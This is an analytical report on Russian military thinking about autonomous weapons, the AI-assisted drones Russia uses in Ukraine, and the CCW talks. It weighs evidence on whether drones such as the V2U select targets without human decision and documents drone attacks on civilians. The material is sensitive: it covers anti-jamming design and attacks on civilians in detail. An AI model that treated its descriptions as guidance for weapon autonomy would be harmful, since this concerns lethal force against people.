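| Yeryomin and Chorny | Help manage reconnaissance, fire and jamming against drones | None stated | Small drones are hard to detect and come in groups |
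| Buravlev and Vetoshkin | Run combat robots, guided weapons and command systems | Setting the goals and limits | Saving soldiers' lives |
| Godunov and colleagues | Advise people, and in some uses remove them from the control of weapons | None stated | Accuracy, speed and fewer human errors |
| Zatsarinny and Ivanov | Control equipment autonomously, process data and guide weapons | Not among the five problems they list | National security |
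| Breshenkov and Nechayev | Find, choose and destroy targets | None, but people answer for the results | Resistance to jamming, fewer troops and fewer losses |

The third column is nearly empty. None of these authors did as much as Colonel Glukhov, the military lawyer, who had asked the state in 2022 to list the decisions that only a person may take.

### Why they want more autonomy

Serzhantov and his co-authors expect weapons to become so effective, and situations to change so fast, that a commander's mistakes will have worse consequences and he may have no time to correct them. They argue that reconnaissance and strike systems will therefore merge into single networks, and that AI-based systems will ensure quick, accurate decisions. The generals call this "the reality of tomorrow" but do not explain what the commander would then do.

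(They also predict battles between "fully or partially autonomous groups", but this probably means troops cut off from the main force and not robots. Such groups may have territory with non-combatants between them, which would make it harder for any weapon to pick the right target.)

Yeryomin and Chorny's article on fighting drones gives the clearest argument from jamming, although it takes the defender's side. They note that interference easily disrupts a small drone's control and navigation channels. Its ground station also emits radiation that is easy to detect, and strikes can destroy the station once it is found. They propose an "Air Defense-EW Barrier", in which electronic warfare troops first try to cut the links of approaching drones and anti-aircraft units then shoot at whatever gets through. Russian drone crews would recognise these weaknesses as their own. The obvious remedy is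 a drone that does not need the link, which Breshenkov and Nechayev recommend. They consider greater autonomy fundamentally important in combat, partly because it makes robots harder to disrupt by attacking their communications.

The third argument is about numbers. Yeryomin and Chorny warn that existing air defences cannot fire fast enough against a group or swarm. Attackers also have a problem with numbers, because a hundred remotely controlled drones need about a hundred operators. Breshenkov and Nechayev want AI to reduce the number of troops a mission takes and the physical and psychological strain on them. Dolzhenkov, Chunikhin and colleagues (2025), also in *Armament and Economics*, write that drone numbers are growing because air defences have restricted the use of aircraft, while small drones used in large quantities have proved effective close to the front.

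Several authors add that robots save soldiers' lives, which Buravlev and Vetoshkin call the most important benefit. This is a good reason to take the crew out of a vehicle, but remote control is enough for that, since an operator two kilometres from his robot is much safer than a driver inside it and can still choose every target. The case for letting the machine choose targets therefore depends on speed, jamming and numbers. Any way of keeping the human decision has to work under those same conditions.

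### The machine advises and the commander decides

The most familiar way to combine AI with human command is to use the software for advice. According to Puranen and Kukkola, Russian authors generally give AI a supporting role in command and seldom endorse the Chinese idea of a "hybrid intelligence" of people and machines. They expect AI to give commanders more reliable information sooner.

Godunov and colleagues both support and undercut this idea in one sentence. They want AI to give real-time recommendations to people who work under constant stress and high risk, but also to exclude people from controlling weapons, or even military equipment in general. They offer no rule for when an army should choose one over the other.

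Advice from software works well when officers have time to consider it. A staff planning tomorrow's attack can ask for three plans, argue about them and reject them all. Advice works less well when officers must identify important targets that move quickly. *Analysis of Reconnaissance Information About Enemy Objects Using Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025), by R. V. Kuklin of the Mikhailovskaya artillery academy, presents methods for picking out such targets automatically, because hitting them in time can affect the outcome of a battle.

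Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stays in place for six minutes after firing. If reporting and software processing take two minutes, and the guns need three to aim and hit, the commander has one minute to decide. He could send a drone for another look, but the launcher would be gone before it arrived. Faster software could give him more time to decide, but armies usually buy it so they can strike sooner.

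Under jamming, a headquarters connected by cable can keep receiving advice and giving orders, but a drone that has lost its link cannot send anyone its target recommendation. When there are many drones, their recommendations may all arrive, but too fast for anyone to examine them. The first way of reconciling the two aims therefore covers much staff work and some artillery fire, but not the weapons for which these authors most want autonomy.

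### Automation bias, or who decides in five seconds

A person who has to approve a machine's advice may do so without checking it enough, simply because it came from a machine. This tendency is called automation bias. People may follow wrong advice, or they may miss something because the machine did not point it out. If the machine draws a red box around a truck, a commander may miss the red cross on its roof, and he may not look at all at a vehicle without a box.

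The problem is older than modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later observed that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

In an invented example of how much a human check can help, software proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

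- A careful operator has two minutes for each target and a camera of his own. He rejects 8 of the wrong targets and, by mistake, 5 of the right ones. That leaves 87 strikes, 2 of them wrong.
- A hurried operator has five seconds for each and sees only what the software shows him. He rejects 1 wrong target and 1 right one. That leaves 98 strikes, 9 of them wrong.

In both cases an army could truthfully claim that a human approved every strike, even though the careful operator prevented most of the mistakes and the hurried one prevented one in ten.

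A person can make a real decision in a few seconds. An air-defence commander may have watched the sky for an hour, know that no friendly aircraft are up, and have already decided to fire at anything fast coming from the east. When such a target appears, he needs only a second because he did most of his deciding earlier. He has his own reason to approve or refuse, which the hurried operator lacks. A good test is whether the person would have answered differently if the recommendation had been wrong. If he would have approved it anyway, the software's recommendation determined the outcome, and his approval only delayed the strike.

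Godunov and colleagues recommend AI advice for people under stress and at high risk, who are least able to question it. They do not discuss how long such a person needs to assess the advice, or whether he should have another source of information. Glukhov had already worried that operators would press whatever button the software recommended.

Planning software can have the same effect more slowly. Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian army studied COA-GPT, a system that drafts possible courses of action for a commander. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), he credits AI with speeding up operations, producing several plans and reducing the mental burden on staffs. The commander's choice among those plans is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because he chooses from the machine's list. If the best plan is missing, he will notice only if he or his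 staff have kept doing some of the planning themselves.

Armies can reduce automation bias by showing the operator the raw image before the recommendation, inserting known errors into the system to see whether he catches them, and protecting him when he rejects a recommendation. These measures all take time or people, which Russian authors hope to save by using AI.

### Machines have no conscience

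Buravlev and Vetoshkin offer what looks like the strongest reason to keep a person in charge. They write that AI has no soul and cannot have one, and that this is its main difference from a human being. People understand their own reasoning through moral and social norms such as responsibility and duty. They also set goals, create new things and have flashes of insight. (On their list of human traits is the inability to harm other people, which is a surprising thing to read in an arms journal.)

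The authors call military use of AI "necessary and justified" where lives are in danger, and they consider falling behind in it the greatest threat to national security. They do not conclude that a machine should never decide to kill. They would use AI where people are in danger, where people waste their energy, and where creativity and insight are not absolutely necessary. This rule makes no exception for situations that call for conscience, so combat qualifies because it is dangerous, even though AI lacks a soul.

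Buravlev and Vetoshkin's claim that humans are superior to AI is also weak. They argue that AI cannot surpass people because people made it, but chess programs beat the people who wrote them. They even concede that AI may outperform an average person in a particular field. Not all Russian theorists agree that machines lack intuition. Puranen and Kukkola report that Vasily Burenok, whom they describe as the leading Russian theorist of military AI, treats intuition as one of its defining features. Kuklin proposes software for tasks that he calls creative, although Buravlev and Vetoshkin reserve creativity for people.

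One advantage of the moral argument over the idea of machine advice is that battlefield conditions do not weaken it. If a machine is unfit to choose whom to kill because it has no conscience, it remains unfit when the radio fails or when a hundred machines are operating at once. Accepting the argument in full would mean giving up some speed and some drones, which may be why Buravlev and Vetoshkin do not apply it to weapons.

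### Are an operator's morals a source of error?

Buravlev and Vetoshkin regard the moral side of the human mind as something a machine can never replace. Russian diplomats take nearly the opposite view when they count an operator's "moral, religious, ethical attitudes" among the sources of harm that autonomous weapons can reduce.

Both sides assume that a machine has no moral attitudes. Their views also overlap more than it first seems, because Buravlev and Vetoshkin list the absence of human "passions" and "vices" among AI's advantages. The two men apparently want to keep people's good qualities and lose the bad ones, but a machine that picks its own targets has neither the good qualities nor the bad.

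The diplomats should have written "hatred" or "prejudice" if they meant operators who hate people of another religion and so take less care to spare them. Such operators exist, and removing them could save lives. According to Puranen and Kukkola, Chinese military scholars praise autonomous weapons for being free of fear, tiredness and anger. Those states cloud a person's judgement, whereas moral and ethical attitudes are part of it.

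Russian law also depends on soldiers having such attitudes. Article 42 of the Criminal Code protects a subordinate who carries out an unlawful order only if he did not know it was unlawful. It therefore relies on someone between the commander and the target being able to recognise a criminal order and disobey it. A drone cannot refuse to carry out a massacre unless a programmer has anticipated that case, so an army that replaces operators with such drones loses this check.

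Autonomous weapons also reflect human attitudes more than the diplomats suggest, because people write the limits. Someone might decide, for example, that every man carrying a long object counts as a fighter, or that one dead civilian for each destroyed truck is acceptable. If that person is cruel or prejudiced, the drones will apply his attitude to every target, whereas the attitudes of a hundred operators would vary. Autonomy removes the operator's hatred, but it can make attacks more humane only if the people who write the limits are humane and careful.

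### The human decides by setting the mission

In the third arrangement, a person chooses the goal and the limits, and the machine works out the rest. Buravlev and Vetoshkin come closest to describing this. They write that an AI system's database may include a "base of goals" that a human draws up, containing a formal description of each goal, the resources for it, the criteria for success and the permissible limits. They are discussing AI systems in general and never apply the idea to a strike, but it could easily be applied to one. For a tank-hunting drone, the goal would be to destroy tanks, the resource one warhead, the criterion a hit, and the limits an area and a period of time.

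Breshenkov and Nechayev assume something similar when they ask for robots that choose the best way to carry out an assigned task. But one of their examples is finding and identifying the target, which makes the task so broad that the machine makes the most important choice.

This arrangement best satisfies the officers' reasons for autonomy. A drone can apply limits in a fraction of a second without a radio link, and one commander can give the same limits to a hundred drones. The arrangement also fits the foreign ministry's position, which puts the human decision at the planning stage. It is therefore the most defensible version for an officer who wants both autonomy and a human decision.

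Its weakness is that everything depends on the limits, which have to be formal enough for a computer. "Only inside this rectangle, until 14:00" is easy to formalise, but "only if the soldier isn't trying to surrender" is very hard. People have to write the moral judgement that Buravlev and Vetoshkin deny to machines into the limits beforehand, and some of it can't be expressed formally. A person who sends a drone to hit one radar on a hilltop has decided nearly everything about the strike, while one who sends it to look for any enemy vehicle in a district for a week has decided very little. None of the six articles specifies how narrow a mission must be before the person who set it can claim to have decided on the strike.

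One commander with a hundred drones also multiplies his own mistakes. If he draws the area wrongly, all hundred will search the wrong place.

### Until the machines are reliable

The last possibility is that people keep the final decision only until the technology is good enough. This is the only one of the four arrangements that is temporary. None of the six articles states it as a rule, but several discuss reliability in a way that suggests it.

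Zatsarinny and Ivanov describe the technical obstacles best. Neural networks produce results that nobody can fully explain. An enemy can tamper with the training data or attack the model itself. Developers need a trusted environment, but Russia has practically no hardware or software components of its own for one, and most Russian AI work still depends on foreign platforms. Zatsarinny and Ivanov want new standards and certification procedures to make AI in military equipment explainable and predictable. In 2025, the foreign ministry wanted to keep almost the same words out of the international talks.

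Even so, Zatsarinny and Ivanov put building AI into military equipment, including autonomous control, first among their priorities. They see unreliability as a reason for more research, testing grounds and data, and do not ask the army to wait.

Godunov and colleagues warn that unreliable systems may have serious consequences and that errors could harm people. They recommend testing and verifying each system for the combat scenario in which troops will use it. They also praise systems that correct their own algorithms as new data comes in, because this helps the systems adapt.

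Testing is also more demanding than the authors suggest. To be 95% sure that a drone misidentifies fewer than one vehicle in 1,000, the army would need about 3,000 independent trials without a single error. A drone that misidentified one vehicle in 1,000 would still pass that many trials about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The army would have to repeat these trials after each significant change to the software, including any that the system makes itself.

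Puranen and Kukkola found that Russian authors writing between 2021 and 2023 expected autonomous combat robots to take another 10 to 15 years, which means they would arrive between 2031 and 2038. Breshenkov and Nechayev repeat a forecast that fully autonomous robots may be in mass use by 2035. They blame many current problems on immature technology and expect progress to solve them. Anyone who defends the human decision because the technology is immature is defending a temporary measure, and would have to give it up once a test went well enough.

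Automation bias makes the waiting period harder. An operator learns to watch software that errs once in 10 cases. But if it errs once in 1,000 and he approves 100 targets a day, he encounters about one mistake every ten days, and by then he has probably stopped looking for them. Human approval therefore becomes least useful just before the army stops requiring it. Operators will also have hardly ever intervened, which an official could cite as proof that they aren't needed.

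Speed, jamming and numbers give the army reasons not to wait for testing at all. According to Puranen and Kukkola, some Russian authors claim that AI could make weapons five to fifteen times more effective. The basis for these figures is unclear, but a commander who believes them and is losing men every day will not want to wait for 3,000 perfect trials.

### Authors who would let the weapon decide

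Breshenkov and Nechayev come closest to openly accepting strikes without a human decision. They write that weapon-control systems on robots will be able to choose and destroy targets on their own, and they present this as a benefit. They describe the final goal of development as robots that need no human participation.

They also claim that practice is ahead of the law. They say that no rules settle who has the power to decide on a drone's combat task or who answers for the decision, and that the law does not provide for robots to decide on strikes. Yet, they say, the use of AI-equipped robots in Ukraine already goes well beyond the existing rules on how independently robots may act. They give no example of a weapon or an incident, so this is weak evidence that Russian robots choose their own targets. It is better evidence that two researchers in a state security force see such practice as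 a reason to change the rules rather than end the practice.

The National Guard authors keep a role for people after the strike, by having the law name the makers and users responsible for a robot's actions. This is a fifth way of reconciling autonomy with human responsibility, in which the machine decides and a human answers for it. The foreign ministry speaks of a person's responsibility for *his own* decisions, but under this proposal someone could be responsible for a decision that no human made.

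The National Guard's other duties make the proposal more troubling. Breshenkov and Nechayev discuss decisions to use weapons or "special means", a Russian term for police equipment such as batons and tear gas, against an "enemy or violator". They claim that giving AI more power over such decisions is already international practice, but they name no country. A violator may be someone who climbs the fence of a guarded airfield in peacetime. IHL would not govern that case. The rules that do are stricter than the rules of war and generally allow lethal force only to protect life. The Geneva talks concern weapons in armed conflict, so a Russian promise made there might not cover such robots.

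Other authors are harder to classify. Godunov and colleagues list removing people from weapons control as one use of AI, but they also want armies to consider moral questions, and they predict that AI weapons will kill far more people than traditional ones because they are more accurate. Serzhantov and his co-authors write that the main rule of future conflict will be that "nothing is forbidden". They seem to be describing how states will behave rather than giving permission for autonomous strikes. In 2019, a defence ministry research institute proposed allowing combat robots to attack, so the idea predates the war in Ukraine.

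### How typical are these views?

The best check is Puranen and Kukkola's survey of Russian military and security periodicals from January 2014 to October 2024, which found a similar split. Authors mostly want AI to support commanders, but they expect the most advanced robots to choose targets, act on them independently and fight in groups. Some have pointed out ethical and legal risks since the early 2020s, and they usually reject the idea of "terminator" androids. The survey cites both Serzhantov's article and Buravlev and Vetoshkin's, so it is not a fully independent check on them.

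The split may explain why so few authors try to reconcile the two aims. Those who write about headquarters can assume that the commander there decides, while those who write about robots are thinking about enemy jamming. The conflict becomes obvious only when a headquarters has to control the robots, and most of these articles do not discuss that case.

The six articles are probably not fully representative. Both *Voennaya Mysl* articles date from the first months of the full-scale war, and the later ones appeared in technical journals or the National Guard's journal. Technical authors tend to write about what a system can do and leave it to others to discuss what it should be allowed to do, so their silence about a human decision may reflect their profession more than their opinion. None of the articles is by an officer who runs a drone unit every day.

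Many Russian military policy papers are secret, as Zysk notes, so an officer who knows the rules for autonomous strikes may not be free to discuss them. The published debate therefore probably includes too many people who are guessing. But the idea of a machine that issues commands is not fringe, since it already appears in the military dictionary that Zysk cites.

Puranen and Kukkola warn that debates among military scholars do not entirely match how the defence ministry and the armed forces see future wars and prepare for them. For example, Serzhantov and his co-authors wrote in the summer of 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine had begun, that military experts considered large-scale wars unlikely before 2030. If senior officers could be so out of touch with what their own army was doing, their views on autonomy are an uncertain guide to what it does with its drones. CSIS's *How Russia Is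 Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which examines wartime development rather than theory, finds that Russia is moving towards autonomous decisions in small steps, especially among units at the front.

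## What human role remains in the AI-assisted weapons Russia uses in Ukraine?

In most of the Russian drones that outsiders know well, a person still chooses the target and software helps the drone hit it. The V2U, a loitering munition that Russian forces began using in early 2025, is probably an exception. Its latest known version has no radio link, so nobody can call it back after launch. The defence ministry has published no rules for using these weapons, so the policy to test them against is the foreign ministry's 2025 rule that a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene and switch off any weapon with AI.

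### Four jobs, and the evidence for who does them

An attack involves four jobs that a person or a machine can do. Navigation is getting the drone to the right area. Recognition is identifying an object, for instance telling a truck from a haystack. Selection is choosing which of the recognised objects to attack, and the decision to strike is the final go-ahead. News reports often call a drone "autonomous" when a machine does only one of these jobs, usually navigation.

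Wreckage is better evidence of what a drone could not do than of what it did. If a drone had no radio, nobody could have piloted it remotely, but a powerful onboard computer may have been used only to navigate by the terrain. Manufacturers make bold claims about their weapons, but they have a commercial interest in doing so. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, holds many of the wrecks, but it has an interest in embarrassing the Western companies whose chips it finds in them. Analysts at research institutes have less at stake, though they mostly depend on the same Ukrainian sources.

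### Lancet and Molniya

ZALA Aero, which is linked to the Kalashnikov arms group, makes the Lancet loitering munition. In the attacks that CSIS describes, a reconnaissance drone films possible targets, and people at the ground station pick one and send its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. One Lancet operator told an interviewer that in the final approach he can switch on an aid called "Ira", which then "takes over and does the job". CSIS traced the name to IRRA, the software that ZALA's civilian drones use to spot fires and faults in energy installations. On this evidence, the Lancet steers itself for the last few seconds, after people have recognised the target, selected it and decided to strike.

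ZALA says retrained neural networks let the Lancet hit particular weak points on a vehicle, and that Lancets have struck fast Ukrainian sea drones. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the Lancet's flight path looked as if a person was steering it.

The software has also failed. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris that nobody had selected. Even when a person chooses the target properly, the drone may hit something else.

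The Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood, matters more than the Lancet because Russia launches far more of them. CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the Lancet. The operator finds a target on a screen and locks onto it. Onboard software then follows the object by its contrast and movement, without identifying whether it is a tank or a bus, and finishes the attack even if jamming cuts the link to the operator.

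A human therefore recognises and selects the target and decides to strike, but cannot call off the attack once the link is lost. For those last seconds, the drone meets the foreign ministry's rule on intervention only if the homing program counts as the upper-level control system. That reading would make no sense, because the program cannot detect a reason to stop.

The Molniya also fits badly with some of the foreign ministry's eight control methods, which include realistic testing and control over production. Volunteers first built it in garages, and the state paid for serial production later. According to CSIS, defence minister Andrei Belousov told military correspondents that he was fully satisfied with decentralised production, including "garage-level development and assembly". He was talking about supply, and a garage can build a good drone. But a state that counts factory inspections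 as human control ought to care who runs the factory, and it is hard to see when anyone would do an Article 36 review of a weapon that goes from a garage to the front. (A draft law on AI that Russia published for discussion in March 2026 would not fill the gap, because it exempts defence and security.)

### Does the V2U choose its own targets?

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) says the key feature of a new Russian AI-powered drone is its ability to search for and select targets autonomously, according to a statement quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025).

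Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists parts recovered from the drone, including a computing module from the American company Nvidia, a high-quality camera, a downward-facing laser sensor and a 128-gigabyte drive. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, thinks the drone navigates by comparing camera images with images stored on the drive. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* gives the same explanation but qualifies it with "presumably". The parts support this explanation, but they don't prove that the drone selects its own targets, because a drone that only matched terrain could use all of them.

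Software would be better evidence. CSIS reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, a widely used program for detecting objects in images, which would be of little use for navigation alone. CSIS also writes that the drone relies on contrast, shape and motion and does not classify what it sees, which is odd because YOLOv5 normally sorts objects into classes such as "car" or "person". If engineers have recovered the program, its list of classes would be the most informative thing in the wreck, because a list with "tank" but not "car" would suggest a very different weapon from one with both.

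The other evidence is that V2Us the Ukrainians recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or any other link to the outside. Those recovered in June and July had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile provider, so a crew could fly them by hand over the mobile network. Partly because of this change, CSIS judges that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

Without a link to the drone, nobody can approve or stop its attack, but a human may still have selected the target. For example, a crew could load the coordinates of one fuel depot before launch, and the drone would then find its own way there, like a small cruise missile.

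The best-known incident also leaves the human role unclear. In May 2025, seven V2Us struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who works closely with the military, said the drones had apparently detected vehicles outside a parcel office and people at a market, formed a circle and attacked. He thinks they recognised each other by the colours on their wings. CSIS treats the attack as a case of drones selecting targets autonomously as a group. It adds that they had left a planned mission, but one could learn that only from their mission files or their crew.

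But V2Us recovered in the two months after this attack still had modems, so a crew may have been watching or flying some of the drones. The modem-free version is more likely to be fully autonomous, but the most detailed account of the V2U choosing targets dates from before that version is known to have appeared. HUR did not say whether the drones can act as a swarm, and CSIS acknowledges that its explanation of the wing colours is an inference.

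In the Long War Journal article, John Hardie considers two explanations if the targets were civilian and the drones did choose them. The software may not yet reliably tell military from civilian objects, or someone may have chosen to program it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because soldiers on both sides use them.

It is also hard to say how common the V2U is. Beskrestnov estimated 30 to 50 launches a day in mid-May 2025. That would be 900 to 1,500 a month, more than the later figure for the Lancet. But the Institute for the Study of War concluded in early June that neither side was using AI drones at scale. All these accounts depend heavily on HUR, Beskrestnov or other Ukrainian specialists, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

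A V2U without a modem raises the same problem under the rule on intervention as the Molniya, but for its whole flight. The "other than ordnance" exclusion does not help Russia, because the 2025 rule is not limited to LAWS. Russia could point instead to limits set before launch. Someone has to load the terrain images, which probably restricts where the drone can fly. Outsiders do not know what other limits are set, if any.

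### Geran drones and drones on a cable

The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, a long-range drone that normally flies to coordinates its planners have entered. In *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, Litnarovych reports that Ukrainian military intelligence (HUR) found AI and new electronics in one upgraded model, marked MS001. The article's publisher, UNITED24 Media, belongs to the Ukrainian government, so this is a single intelligence claim without independent confirmation. An Nvidia chip could support either of two roles for the AI. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, the AI might help the drone find a target that a planner chose, such as a power station. It might instead let the drone look for a target of its own.

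Drones guided by fibre-optic cable are the simplest case, because the pilot does all four jobs. The cable unrolls behind the drone and carries video to the pilot and commands back, and jamming cannot block these signals. The Institute for the Study of War says that Russian developers probably worked on these drones to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature, and that the drones were causing Ukraine serious trouble from mid-2024. Onboard homing is still needed because the cable adds weight and reduces the payload. But the cable weakens the officers' argument that jamming forces an army to let machines choose targets, at least at short range.

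| Weapon | Navigation | Recognition | Selection | Decision to strike | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Machine and operator | Human, with software help | Human | Human | Fair: an operator's account, footage and independent analysis |
| Molniya | Operator, then homing software | Human | Human | Human, irrevocable if the link fails | Fair: independent analysis |
| V2U with a modem | Machine or operator | Probably machine | Disputed | Unclear | Good on parts, weak on behaviour |
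| V2U without a modem | Machine | Probably machine | Probably machine, or planners before launch | No human after launch | Good on the missing link, fair on the rest |
| Geran-2, model MS001 | Mostly machine | Unknown | Planners, perhaps also machine | Planners at launch, as far as is known | Weak: one intelligence claim |
| Fibre-optic drone | Human | Human | Human | Human | Good: the design requires a pilot |

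### Where the figure of 577 deaths comes from

Russia's foreign ministry argues in Geneva that automation makes weapons more accurate and so better at sparing civilians. Gerald Mako rejects this in his article for the Lieber Institute, writing that AI-assisted drones have "markedly degraded civilian protection" in Ukraine. He cites 2025 figures for short-range drones of 577 civilians killed, 3,288 injured and a 120 per cent rise in casualties.

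The figures are genuine and come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's press release of 12 January 2026, *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022*. The mission had counted 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024, so total casualties rose by 120 per cent, from 1,754 to 3,865. Deaths alone rose by 155 per cent.

But the UN monitors counted casualties from short-range drones of every kind, not just AI-assisted ones, and the press release does not mention AI. They also included casualties in areas that Russia occupies, such as a woman killed in Horlivka, so the total is not a count of people harmed by Russia.

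This evidence does not tie any share of the 577 deaths to AI, but some of the casualties probably did involve it. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025), a separate UN body of three experts, names the Molniya among the drones that Russian forces used against civilians, and CSIS says that every mass-produced Molniya has basic homing software. In those attacks, an operator would normally have locked onto the target first. The Commission also names the VT-40, a quadcopter that explodes on impact, and modified Chinese Mavic drones that drop explosives. It does not attribute target selection by AI to any of them.

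The UN figures may not include the V2U's victims. The monitors put the range of short-range drones at about 30 kilometres and treat large munitions that fly hundreds of kilometres as a separate category. Estimates of the battery-powered V2U's range run from 40 to 80 kilometres, so it could fall into either category.

Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* reports UN figures of 111 people killed and 710 injured by short-range drones in July 2026, the highest monthly total of the war. That is about two and a half times the monthly average for 2025. These figures don't measure what AI does either, for the same reasons.

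### Better aim and worse targets

A fair test of Russia's claim would compare similar units attacking similar targets with and without the software, and count the civilians hit per hundred strikes. Nobody seems to have published one. Casualties can rise just because armies launch more drones or the drones fly further. *Deadly Drones* (2025), a UN mission bulletin, reports that the drones' range grew from about 10 to about 30 kilometres in a year, which brought more towns within reach.

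The bulletin's monitors found that drones can drop an explosive through the windscreen of a moving car or the ventilation hatch in the roof of a bus. They conclude that technical advances have made attacks more precise but have not made civilians safer. This supports Russia's view that the weapons are accurate but contradicts its assumption that accuracy protects civilians.

In a hypothetical example, crews launch 1,000 drones, 950 at military targets and 50 at civilian cars. If 40% of the drones hit their targets, they hit 20 cars. If better guidance raises that rate to 80%, they hit 40 cars. Total misses fall from 600 to 200, which helps people who live near the military targets. Whether civilians are safer overall depends on how many of the avoided misses would have hit them and how many civilian cars the crews choose to attack.

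The pattern of casualties also suggests that pilots were choosing targets badly. About two-thirds of the civilian casualties of short-range drones were men, compared with the usual 50 to 55 per cent for other weapons in Kherson region. Unlike a shell, a drone has a camera that lets its pilot tell men from women. The monitors think that pilots may have assumed, without checking, that men were soldiers.

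### Operators who could see their targets

On 8 October 2024, a 68-year-old man near Antonivka, in Kherson region, noticed a drone following his car. He got out, pulled at his grey hair to show that he was old, and raised his hands to show that he was unarmed. The drone's operator dropped a shell on him, but he survived and described the attack to UN monitors. Colonel Glukhov wanted machines to stop at signals such as raised hands, but in this case a human saw the signal, or could easily have seen it, and still attacked.

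By the end of April 2025, the mission had documented 3,030 civilian casualties from short-range drones, including 395 deaths. At least 237 attacks on civilian cars and buses caused some of these casualties. In Marhanets on 23 April 2025, a drone hit a bus taking miners and plant workers to their shift, killing ten people and injuring 57. Drones had also attacked ambulances and rescue workers in government-held areas at least 29 times, although Ukrainian ambulances carry distinctive emblems.

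The Commission of Inquiry went further than the monitors, finding in *They are hunting us*, its May 2025 paper on Kherson, that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity. By October it had extended that finding to more than 300 kilometres along the Dnipro and added the crime of forcible transfer, because the attacks had driven thousands of people from their homes. It interviewed 226 people and established where 247 of the videos had been filmed. All the short-range drones in these attacks had live cameras, which in its view left "no doubt about the knowledge and intent of the perpetrators".

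These operators had more control than most advocates of meaningful human control ask for. They could see the target, had time to look, and could break off the attack. Such control lets an operator obey the law and gives investigators someone to question, but it doesn't ensure that he obeys. On the evidence of the two UN bodies, operators broke the law in many attacks, and the Commission found that these attacks were part of commanders' organised policy.

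A drone that can attack only tanks would be an improvement on human operators who hunt cyclists, if the army really did limit it to tanks. The Russian foreign ministry makes roughly this argument, without the condition, when it discusses operators' errors and attitudes. But the same chain of command that directs the operators would set the drone's limits. Posts on Telegram channels that publish Russian drone footage declare parts of Kherson a "red zone" where any moving vehicle is a legitimate target. (The UN monitors could not establish whether the people who run the channels belong to the army.) A drone could easily follow that rule, and it would attack every moving bus in the zone. It would still have a permitted area and a permitted type of target, two of the limits that the foreign ministry counts as human control.

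### Russia's response

Russian officials generally deny that their forces target civilians, but they have not given the Commission a detailed answer. Russia does not recognise the Commission and, by October 2025, had not answered 35 of the Commission's written requests for access, information and meetings.

Russian authorities, in turn, report that Ukrainian attacks killed 253 civilians and injured 1,872 inside Russia in 2025, counting all weapons. For the first half of 2026 they report 250 killed and 1,596 injured, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The mission could not verify the 2025 figures because it has no access to Russia and little public information. The Commission could not verify Russian reports of Ukrainian drone attacks in occupied areas, because it had no access and feared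 for witnesses' safety, and Russia did not answer its questions about those attacks either.

The accusations have some basis. The UN mission found that 11 per cent of the short-range drone casualties it documented up to April 2025 were in occupied territory, including 61 deaths. Drones there also hit civilian cars, buses and ambulances. The monitors could not review footage from Ukrainian drones, because Ukraine had not published any. They also criticised both armies for using civilian vehicles. The practice makes it harder for an operator to tell who is inside, which might excuse a mistake about an unmarked van but not an attack on a marked ambulance.

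In Zhdanova's OSCE statement, Russia applied the Commission's reasoning to Ukrainian drone crews. If what a crew sees on its screen is evidence of intent, the same is true for crews on the Russian bank of the Dnipro.

The Commission says those crews belong to units under Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky, who commands the "Dnepr" group of forces. When the defence minister visited his headquarters in July 2025, Teplinsky briefed him on a control system that lets the group use drones "according to a unified plan" and track their use. If the system works as he described, the defence ministry may have records of which unit launched which drone that it could use to answer the accusations.

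## What did Russia defend and obtain in the weapons talks up to November 2026?

Russian diplomats argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons need no new treaty. By the end of the CCW's review conference in November 2026, they had avoided committing Russia to one, but they had accepted 2028 as the target date for an "instrument" whose legal status was undecided. The defence ministry seems to have left the public argument to the foreign ministry, so it is unclear how much of the position came from the military.

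### The case against a treaty

Russia's main argument at the November conference was that existing international law fully applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems and needs no modernisation or adaptation, according to Konstantin Vorontsov, deputy director of the foreign ministry's arms control department, whom Kommersant quoted from TASS. A year earlier, his *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Vorontsov, 2025) said that this law forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, requires precautions and Article 36 reviews, and limits what the planner of an operation may decide. He saw no convincing grounds for adding to it. Le Poidevin, a Reuters reporter, names India and Turkey among the states that agree with Russia.

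Supporters of a treaty also think that existing law applies, but they doubt that it is enough. The ICRC wants two bans. A ban on weapons with unpredictable effects arguably just restates the old prohibition on indiscriminate attacks, so Russia can fairly call it unnecessary. But IHL lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be a new rule, which states would have to write. There is a precedent in the CCW, whose members banned blinding lasers although general IHL already applied to their use.

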